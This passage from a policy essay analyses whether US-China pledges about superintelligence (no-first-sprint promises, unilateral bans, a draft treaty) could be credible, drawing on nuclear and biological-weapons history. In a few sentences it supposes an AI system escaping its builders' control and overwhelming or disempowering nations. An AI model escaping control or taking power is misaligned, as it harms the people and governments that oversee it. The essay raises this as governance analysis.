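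This calculation is too pessimistic if a strong penalty is in place. A penalty of 50 would also restrain a new government that valued dominance at 50. New leaders are a danger only if they value dominance above the penalty, at 80 for example. Still, B would have to allow for the possibility that a penalty it considered safe could fail, either because new leaders valued dominance more or because growth had made the penalty smaller.

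### Doubts that lower the bar

So far B has been sure that A will gain a decisive lead unless B attacks. Patell and Guest regard this as the hardest case for restraint but an unrealistic one. In practice, B would have doubts about the lead.

These doubts multiply. If B thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a decisive lead was possible, an 80 per cent chance that A would be the one to get it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would last long enough to use, the overall chance would be 20 per cent. B's expected loss from waiting is that chance, times the chance that A is aggressive, times 100. With the other numbers unchanged, and no binding penalty on A, this gives the following thresholds:

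| Chance that A gains a usable decisive lead | How likely B must think A's restraint before it holds back |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% or less | Any likelihood will do |

At 20 per cent, B would not attack if it thought A was at least as likely to be restrained as aggressive, and diplomacy or a consistent record might persuade it of that. Below 10 per cent, B would not attack even if it knew A's government was aggressive.

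The thresholds also depend on how much B would lose by attacking and how likely the attack is to work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless research, although they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. If B would lose 60 points in a war instead of 10, it would hold back even if it was certain of A's lead and thought restraint only 40 per cent likely. If B could launch a secret cyberattack and lose only 1 point, it would need to be 99 per cent sure of A's restraint to hold back. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a cyberattack would end a rival's AI programme. If an attack that would lose B 10 points had only an even chance of working, the threshold would fall from 90 to 80 per cent.

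The risk of losing control of AI makes the promise less useful even if B believes it. Delaney points out that an AI system that escaped American control might disempower China as thoroughly as an American government that set out to do so. If B thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of such an accident, and that it would be as bad as domination, B would attack even if it had no doubt about the other government's good intentions.

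### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the strongest reason to doubt that a decisive lead is possible. Invading a country that could still hit a few of the invader's cities would be a grave risk, however good the invader's AI and drones were. Such a country could also resist blackmail over its most vital interests. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, the two researchers argue that a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal would still leave enough weapons to do unacceptable damage. They add that the United States did not try to conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons. That is encouraging evidence about how leaders behave with a great advantage, but it is a single case, and the early American arsenal was too small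 to provide a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense.

Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that submarines and mobile launchers are safe mainly because finding them all costs too much, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that spot submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones that follow them. It could also put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit to stop any missiles that survived its first strike.

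Judging by Pimpale's own numbers, this seems harder than it sounds. In the article's main example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, and the defender gains the advantage once the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the two weapons equally expensive. Pimpale also uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from components and production. Pimpale expects those to become cheaper too, with the largest savings on military products because of their heavy paperwork and security requirements.

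Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers narrower military uses of AI and concludes that it is too early to judge empirically how they will affect nuclear stability. Horowitz expects the effect to depend mainly on how confident states are that they could retaliate after a first strike. A government with that confidence can tolerate doubts about a rival's promise, but one that is losing it needs much more reassurance and has more reason to take risks with its own nuclear forces.

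### What AI progress in 2026 has changed

The doubt that has weakened most is about whether AI can speed up its own development. If it can, a small lead might grow very quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of this feedback loop were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become crucial to building new AI systems.

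It has also become harder to argue that AI can't do the intellectual work behind new weapons. Pimpale points to OpenAI's discoveries in mathematics and physics, and to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws. Such a model might help an attacker confuse or delay an early-warning system, though Pimpale thinks a complete takeover of the system is unlikely. AI is less advanced in the other kinds of engineering that the plan requires.

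The physical obstacles have changed much less. Even if an AI system can design a better satellite, a state still has to launch thousands of them, and the first satellite in the American radar constellation that Pimpale describes is not due to launch until 2028. A rival that saw the rest being launched would have time to build more missiles or hide them better, although the state it was competing against could build more cheaply.

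It also remains unclear who would get a decisive lead, or for how long. Delaney argues that the gap between countries matters more than who first crosses some threshold, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not give the United States supremacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise suggest that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over today's systems but not over a competitor only slightly behind. The follower might also steal the leader's models. Delaney thinks this could keep the gap small even during very rapid progress, but adds that China might have too few chips to make full use of them.

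A short-lived lead would frighten B less than a permanent one, because B might survive by waiting. But B would also have some reason to worry that would not exist with a permanent lead, because an aggressive A would be under pressure to act before the lead disappeared. The same fear of leaving a lead unused raised the necessary penalty from 50 to 55.

All of this affects B only through what its leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely for now. They expect the danger to be greatest if a rival's AI systems were clearly and rapidly improving themselves. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, partly because Delaney expects Chinese awareness of AI to grow.

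Suppose B's leaders think A has a 20 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead and is 60 per cent likely to be restrained. They would hold back. If new evidence of AI speeding up AI research raised their estimate of A's chance of a decisive lead to 50 per cent, they would attack, even though A had done nothing to make its promise less sincere.

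## Pledging not to sprint first

A government whose work on advanced AI worries its rivals could promise not to start an all-out race. The obvious model is no first use, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them. Governments have been making, doubting and refusing this pledge for more than sixty years.

### The record of no first use

China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test. The promise gave up very little, because China had no missile that could reach the United States and attacking either superpower would have been suicidal. China has kept the same wording as its arsenal has grown. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that the pledge applies "at any time and under any circumstances". China has also tried to make the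 pledge mutual. It sent a draft treaty to the United States, Russia, Britain and France in 1994, and in 2024 it suggested a joint political statement as an alternative.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made the same promise to the United Nations in June 1982. After the Cold War, historians could compare it with the war plans of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) draws on East German army files that describe an invasion of Western Europe in which 78 to 90 tactical nuclear weapons would have supported East German troops. The planners intended to use some of these first and had already chosen targets. The alliance's exercises seemed to leave out nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s but included them again by 1988. In 1989, officers rehearsed hitting one West German region with 76 nuclear weapons.

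This is evidence that the pledge was a lie, but not proof. Boll found no record of how political leaders would have authorised a nuclear strike. East Germany could not have made that decision, because Moscow kept sole control of the warheads and of any order to use them, as Kramer (1995) showed in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*. An army can rehearse for an order that its government never means to give. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the Soviet general staff, told American researchers that the Soviet Union had never meant to use nuclear weapons first, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

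NATO could not have known at the time whether Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge was sincere, because Soviet missiles, targets and exercises would have been much the same either way. An insincere Soviet Union therefore gave up nothing by making the pledge.

Better intelligence might not have helped either. East German spies inside NATO obtained the alliance's real war plans, which were essentially defensive. But East German and Soviet leaders decided that the plans were cover for a coming first strike, according to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*.

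Russia dropped its no-first-use pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were in decline. India adopted one after its nuclear tests of 1998, but in 2003 it reserved the right to answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. In 2019 its defence minister said that future policy would depend on circumstances. *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Zhao, 2022) calls China's pledge the only unconditional one.

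The United States has always refused to pledge that it won't use nuclear weapons first. During the Cold War, it relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to stop Soviet tanks from overrunning its allies. The Obama administration considered the pledge in 2016 and decided against it, and the Biden administration rejected it in its 2022 nuclear review. Zhao (2026) writes in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that Washington keeps the option of first use for extreme circumstances that threaten its own vital interests or those of its allies. The current administration shows no sign of giving it up. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, on the need for "rationally employable, limited options" in a war between great powers. These refusals suggest that American officials think the pledge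 would matter. They worry that allies in Europe and Asia would believe it, even if Beijing did not.

### Does China mean it?

On 16 October 2026, exactly 62 years after the first test, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that the policy had not changed and would not. In the speech, which the state news agency Xinhua covered in *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026), he also argued that openness about intentions currently matters more than openness about forces, and that the pledge is the most useful transparency China can offer. That argument won't satisfy anyone who doubts the pledge, because it uses the pledge as evidence for itself.

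Outside analysts look at China's forces instead, starting with where it keeps its warheads. A state planning a surprise attack needs its warheads on its missiles, while one that intends only to retaliate can leave them in storage, provided that enough would survive an attack. Storing warheads separately therefore hurts an aggressive state more than a restrained one, which makes it a useful signal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and keeps nearly all of them apart from their launchers. They add that Xi Jinping's purges of the missile force make it unlikely that he would hand warheads over to the military in normal times.

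Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, went through the signs that would suggest China was abandoning the pledge.

| Possible sign | What Cheng found |
|---|---|
| More warheads mounted on missiles | Yes, an estimated 24 in 2024 |
| Higher alert | Yes, with drills in which some units stand ready to launch quickly |
| Exercises in which China uses nuclear weapons first | No. Troops practise launching after an enemy nuclear strike, in simulated radioactive contamination |
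| Official statements that omit the pledge | One in 2013, but not in 2019 or 2025 |
| More Chinese writers calling for an end to the pledge | No, they remain a minority |

Cheng concludes that China still follows the policy. The two changes that did occur could be preparations for faster retaliation. China's roughly 350 new missile silos are ambiguous in the same way, and outsiders disagree about how many are in use. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports an American intelligence allegation that about a third of the silos at the new bases hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues, however, found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

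China also seems to be preparing its nuclear forces to launch when satellites and radars detect an incoming attack, before the first warhead lands. Chinese officials could regard such a launch as retaliation, but if the alarm were false, or the incoming missiles carried conventional explosives, China would have used nuclear weapons first.

Many American analysts discount the pledge simply because no one can hold China to it in a desperate war. Chinese officials have said privately that they might use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit their nuclear forces. A Chinese military text from 2004 lists other situations that might justify nuclear threats, including attacks on major cities, though it also reaffirms the pledge. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's survival. Song Minghang, a Chinese graduate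 student whom Cheng cites, wrote that any country would abandon its doctrine if its existence were at stake.

Others in Washington are less dismissive. Mount (2024) argued in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* that such pledges still have value. China's record gives reason to believe that it won't start a nuclear war in ordinary circumstances, when it would have little to gain from one, but the record is much weaker evidence of what China would do if it were losing a war.

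### A pledge for AI

A no-first-dash pledge would be a promise not to start an all-out sprint to superintelligence unless a rival does so first. A government might word it like this:

> Our government will not begin an all-out effort to build superintelligence unless another state begins one first. We will treat an effort as all-out if a government directs more than a quarter of its country's AI computing power to it, or if AI systems choose and carry out most of the research on their own successors. This promise covers every company and laboratory on our territory, whether or not we ordered the work. If we believe another state has begun such an effort, we will give it our evidence and 30 days to answer before we begin our own.

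The thresholds are only illustrations.

Nobody appears to have published a pledge under this name, but several proposals come close. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. That would rule out attacking a rival's project, but not sprinting ahead of it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that in a calmer period many countries could jointly supervise a slow "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop better AI systems. This would restrain the most dangerous part of a sprint, but one state could not promise it alone. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) wants the two countries to agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes.

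### Where the nuclear comparison fails

If a state used a nuclear weapon, the world would probably know within hours, but no single event would reveal a sprint. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *towards mutually assured cooperation*, predicts that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive. A government could therefore break the pledge without anyone noticing, or keep it and still be accused of breaking it.

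An AI sprint is slower than a missile attack, so a president who hears that a rival has started to sprint may have weeks, rather than minutes, to find out whether the report is true.

The more serious difference is that a state that lets its rival sprint first may have no equivalent of nuclear retaliation. China can promise no first use because it could still retaliate after an attack. Its mobile launchers shelter in tunnels across vast mountain ranges, and Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible even for a large nuclear power to destroy them all. By contrast, a Lowy Institute commentary argues that the first country to build AI that can match people at most intellectual work would win almost everything, and that the fear of losing could push both sides to launch unsafe systems. Mazarr disagrees because he doesn't expect gradual and uneven progress to give either side an absolute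 advantage.

The danger of waiting depends largely on how soon the rival notices. Suppose a sprint makes AI progress five times faster than usual. If the rival notices after one month, the sprinter has made five months of ordinary progress and the rival one, a gap of four months. If the rival then sprints at the same speed, it can cover that distance in a little over three weeks. If it notices only after six months, the gap is two years, and covering it takes nearly five months, while the sprinter keeps advancing. If AI research also speeds itself up, as Delaney thinks possible, the delay matters even more.

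A pledge is also worth more from some states than others. A country that is years behind gives up little by promising not to sprint, much as China gave up little in 1964. If two countries are level, a short burst of speed could decide which one wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when two self-interested states would pause work on superintelligence, and finds that the temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. A believable pledge would reassure a rival most at that point, but a government would also have the most reason to break it.

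### What would count as a sprint?

The pledge needs some test of when ordinary development has become a sprint. There are at least four plausible signs, and each could mislead.

| Sign | Why it might indicate a sprint | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger training run | More computing power generally produces more capable AI | Companies regularly train larger models anyway, and better methods can achieve the same result with fewer chips |
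| AI systems doing most AI research | A small lead could grow very quickly | From outside, the data centre may look as it did when customers were using it |
| A state megaproject | Governments rarely spend so much on a technology without a strategic aim | A government could get the same result through contracts with companies |
| Sudden secrecy | A state that is breaking the pledge has something to hide | Companies hide their methods from competitors and protect their models from thieves |

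Training runs are the easiest to define, since a government can estimate how many calculations one requires. But governments may try to evade any fixed limit. Suppose the pledge defined a sprint as a training run at least ten times as large as the largest so far. A government could carry out a run nine times as large, then another nine times as large as that. It would then be using 81 times the original computing power without having broken its pledge.

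AI doing its own research is closer to what rivals fear, but it is much harder to observe. The second threshold in the sample text depends on who chooses the experiments, which satellites can't detect. Even insiders might disagree about who chose them if a team of AI agents suggested a hundred experiments and an engineer approved them all with little review.

A state megaproject would be easier to recognise. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in Rendall et al.) to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If Congress funded such a programme, Chinese officials could reasonably call it a sprint. Secrecy can also expose a project, as it did with the original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist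 Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but an analyst who drew the same conclusion from an AI company's silence would often be wrong, because the company may just be hiding its methods from competitors.

A rival would be safer relying on a combination of signs than on any one. It might treat a large training run as normal if the developer described it openly, but as a warning if the run coincided with new secrecy and a sudden diversion of chips from paying customers. The rival would still have to worry about projects it hadn't found. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out hidden AI systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country, which is far more intrusive than watching a few known laboratories.

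### A sprint that nobody ordered

Imagine that country A has pledged not to sprint first. In March one of its companies lets AI agents run some of its research, because they are cheaper than new staff. The results are good, so by June the agents are choosing and running most of the experiments, and the company produces a better model every six weeks instead of every six months. No official has asked for this, and the government learns about it in July, when the company's head offers the defence ministry the latest model.

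Intelligence officers in country B have noticed that the company has stopped hiring researchers, moved chips away from its customers and tightened its security. They conclude that A is sprinting.

If the pledge covered only government projects, A would have kept its word even if one of its companies sprinted, but B would face the same danger. A government that wanted to sprint could leave its companies alone and buy the results, so an insincere government would give up nothing by making the pledge. Rivals who already regard private AI laboratories as part of the state, as Chinese military researchers regarded DeepMind, would expect this.

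The sample text closes the loophole by covering every company. But that means A broke its promise in June, before its government knew anything had happened. An honest government would hesitate to make a promise that a private company could break, especially if it had no legal power to stop the work.

One solution is for A to promise that, within 30 days of learning of such a project, it will either slow the project down or tell its rivals. A could then plead ignorance only for a limited time, and it would have good reason to require companies to report automated research. B could also judge A by its actions in July. If the defence ministry bought the model and kept quiet, it would hardly matter that nobody had ordered the sprint.

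### When each side thinks the other has started

A conditional pledge restrains a government only while that government believes its rival is holding back. How much suspicion the pledge can withstand depends on how much the government fears an AI catastrophe.

Suppose two evenly matched states each value winning at 100 and losing at zero. If neither sprints, each has an even chance of winning. If one sprints, it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, the other has a 10 per cent chance, and there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe for both. If both sprint, each has a 40 per cent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is the risk Roussel and colleagues attach to racing, and the other numbers are invented.

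| Loss from a catastrophe | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival sprints | How sure it must be that the rival is sprinting before it sprints too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sprint | Sprint | It sprints regardless |
| 200 | Hold back | Sprint | More than 20% |
| 300 | Hold back | Sprint | More than 57% |
| 700 | Hold back | Hold back | It never sprints |

A government would both make this pledge sincerely and need its condition only in the middle two rows. At 100 it would be lying, and at 700 it could promise never to sprint, whatever its rival did. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern, including a middle case in which both states prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will exploit it.

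Suppose both governments put the loss at 200, and each thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the other has already begun to sprint. Both keep their pledges. Then a mistaken intelligence report raises A's estimate to 25 per cent, and A starts to sprint. B correctly detects A's sprint and starts its own. Each government sincerely says that it was responding to the other. China would break its no-first-use pledge in the same way if it launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm.

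Each side could already make such a case. American opponents of a halt to superintelligence research point to a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced. Chinese officials could point to the Manhattan Project recommendation and to Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". Rendall and colleagues do not think China is bent on racing to superintelligence yet, but American officials might not wait for proof. Two governments that made the pledge now would have to agree that nothing either country had done so far counted as a sprint. Otherwise, each could declare on the first day that the other had released it from its promise.

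They would also need a way to ask each other questions. In September 2026 Washington announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements don't restrain either side and include no means of verification. Still, A could use the channel to ask why a company in B had stopped serving customers, and A's analysts could compare B's explanation with what they already knew.

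B would have good reason to give a reassuring answer even if it were sprinting, because every week of delay would help it. The 30 days in the sample text would protect an honest government from a hasty accusation, but a government sprinting at five times the normal speed of progress would gain another four months' lead in that time.

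## Forswearing superintelligence altogether

A government that promises only not to sprint first may still reach superintelligence at an ordinary pace, so its rivals have to keep judging whether its pace counts as a sprint. It could spare them that judgement by promising not to build superintelligence at all. Scientists, campaigners and some legislators want governments to make this promise, but no government appears to have made it yet.

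### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

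The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. More than 15,000 people signed on the first day, according to the Future of Life Institute. By mid-2026 the count on its website was about 134,000.

If a government adopted this wording as a pledge, a rival would want to know who decides when scientists agree and the public has consented. A government that appointed its own experts and commissioned its own polls could release itself from the pledge whenever it liked. Voters might make that harder. In a March 2026 American poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69 per cent agreed with a prohibition on these terms and 9 per cent disagreed. The Future of Life Institute is behind both the declaration and the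 campaign for a ban, so the poll is not neutral evidence. Still, voters who have little reason to punish a leader for being too tough on a rival may care much more if the leader breaks a promise that protects their own lives.

### Legislators who want a ban

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover systems well short of what most people call superintelligence. The bill would also direct the government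 to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence being built anywhere.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The day before the bill appeared, Trump repeated at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

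In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a ban on superintelligent AI for the Labour MP Alex Sobel to introduce. The government does not back it, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills usually have little chance of becoming law. ControlAI has also persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to support a milder statement in favour of binding regulation of the most powerful AI, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. In Canada, AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 MPs and senators want their government to negotiate an international prohibition under the slogan "trust but verify".

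Governments have asked for less. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for compulsory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Those measures would regulate the race without ending it. In November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) even affirmed a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence", provided it was safe and widely available.

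### Would a race defeat its own purpose?

People who want their country to build superintelligence first usually argue that it would bring a decisive military advantage, which a rival must not have. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that the advantage would be decisive, and conclude that racing would be disastrous. If superintelligence can overwhelm any army, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The system could also escape control and overwhelm the country that built it. Even if it stays under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own courts and parliament.

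Katzke and Futerman consider how a state might race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival wouldn't be racing and the state would have nobody to beat. The state might keep its project secret, but the data centres would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If foreign spies can steal the work, the state loses its lead, and if they can't, their government has more reason to attack.

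Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even a rather distrustful government should hold back.

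That result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a government would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth 12, the government would race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's remark at the United Nations suggests that he thinks winning alone is worth a great deal. Katzke and Futerman make a strong case against that view, but their argument will restrain only leaders who accept it, and each government must also believe that the other side's leaders accept it.

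In one hypothetical example, distrust alone leads a government to build superintelligence. American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they develop it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will develop it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. If inspections cut the chance of China developing it to 5 per cent, they would stop, even though they still didn't fully trust China.

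### A ban by one country

If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, Chinese officials would learn much more from it than from a presidential speech, because American companies would have to stop their most valuable work, executives who carried on would risk prison, and thousands of engineers would know if the work had continued. A government that intended to cheat would have to stop openly using its best companies and rebuild the project in secret, and in return it might gain some time without sabotage.

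But the Chinese government could fully believe an American ban and still keep working toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only around six months. The United States would then have lost its lead by keeping its pledge. The same ban in a country with no leading AI company would not reassure anyone worried about the United States or China.

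On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The army then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but has no inspectors.

The Soviet government went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. At its peak the whole programme employed roughly 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but under the convention they could only complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow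 had a veto.

Many who ran the Soviet programme seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. The American government may have encouraged this mistaken belief. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false evidence of a secret American programme.

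The Politburo's own beliefs are less clear. Soviet biologists, led by Yuri Ovchinnikov, had also persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapons possible, and that the country had fallen behind in it. Some officials may have used the idea that the Americans were cheating as an excuse for a programme they wanted anyway.

Even an open-minded Soviet analyst would have found it hard to believe Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that germs were much use on a battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so an insincere president would have lost little by making it. The army destroyed its stocks, but a laboratory can grow new ones quickly, and scientists who develop vaccines handle the same microbes as those who develop weapons.

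Banning superintelligence would be a far greater sacrifice for the United States than giving up biological weapons was, and so a stronger signal. Outsiders would still find it about as hard to tell whether the country was complying, because it would keep large data centres for the AI it still allowed. The United States could also survive being wrong about the Soviet Union, because Soviet biological weapons never neutralised its nuclear arsenal. A country that gave up superintelligence while its rival secretly built it might not recover.

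### An offer to stop if others do

A government can avoid losing its lead by promising to stop only if its rivals stop too. But a government that doesn't want to stop can make the same offer, expect a refusal and blame the other side. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both supported slowing down if others do, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* points out, but their companies have kept building.

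A rival can learn more from an offer that includes a date, a list of data centres and an invitation to inspectors, because a government that is bluffing risks having the offer accepted. But even a detailed offer may reveal little if it requires the rival to take the first risk.

The United States made such an offer in June 1946, when it had a few atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

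Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and then work out how to enforce the ban. The Soviet government also insisted on keeping its veto.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its monopoly before it could check whether Stalin was building a bomb. Stalin was building one, and the Soviet Union tested it in August 1949. Each government had proposed an order of events that would have suited it just as well if it planned to cheat, so the other could learn little from the proposal about whether it was sincere.

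### A treaty

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. In their draft treaty, each country promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Most of the treaty's limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of how much computing power went into it.

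| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using only listed methods |
| Training a model with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Allowed without monitoring |
| Training an existing model further, with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
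| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its R1 model, which came out in January 2025, so training a new model on that scale would use four times the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is little for a company but far more than most private owners could afford. Member countries would track down existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and admit inspectors to check how they were being used. They would also ban research that could lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to enforce.

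If someone trained a model over the limits without permission, the treaty would presume that they were aiming for superintelligence, so an inspector would not have to prove intent. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining a sprint.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council that runs the arrangement. Other countries could join the treaty, and those that didn't would lose access to AI chips. Members could punish a violator with sanctions and, if those failed, take stronger action to disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues think a pact between the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before a company in another country caught up.

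The restrictions might stay in place for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them after years of successful research on keeping AI under control, and after governments have found ways to prevent its misuse. The Council acts only by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could lawfully declare on its own that the danger had passed. A rival would have more reason to trust this arrangement than a national ban that one parliament could repeal.

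The consensus rule could also protect a country that cheats. The draft requires the Council to approve challenge inspections (inspections of a suspected site), so either the United States or China could block one on its own soil. Baruch would have objected to this veto, but without it both countries might refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto by letting each country use its own satellites and spies.

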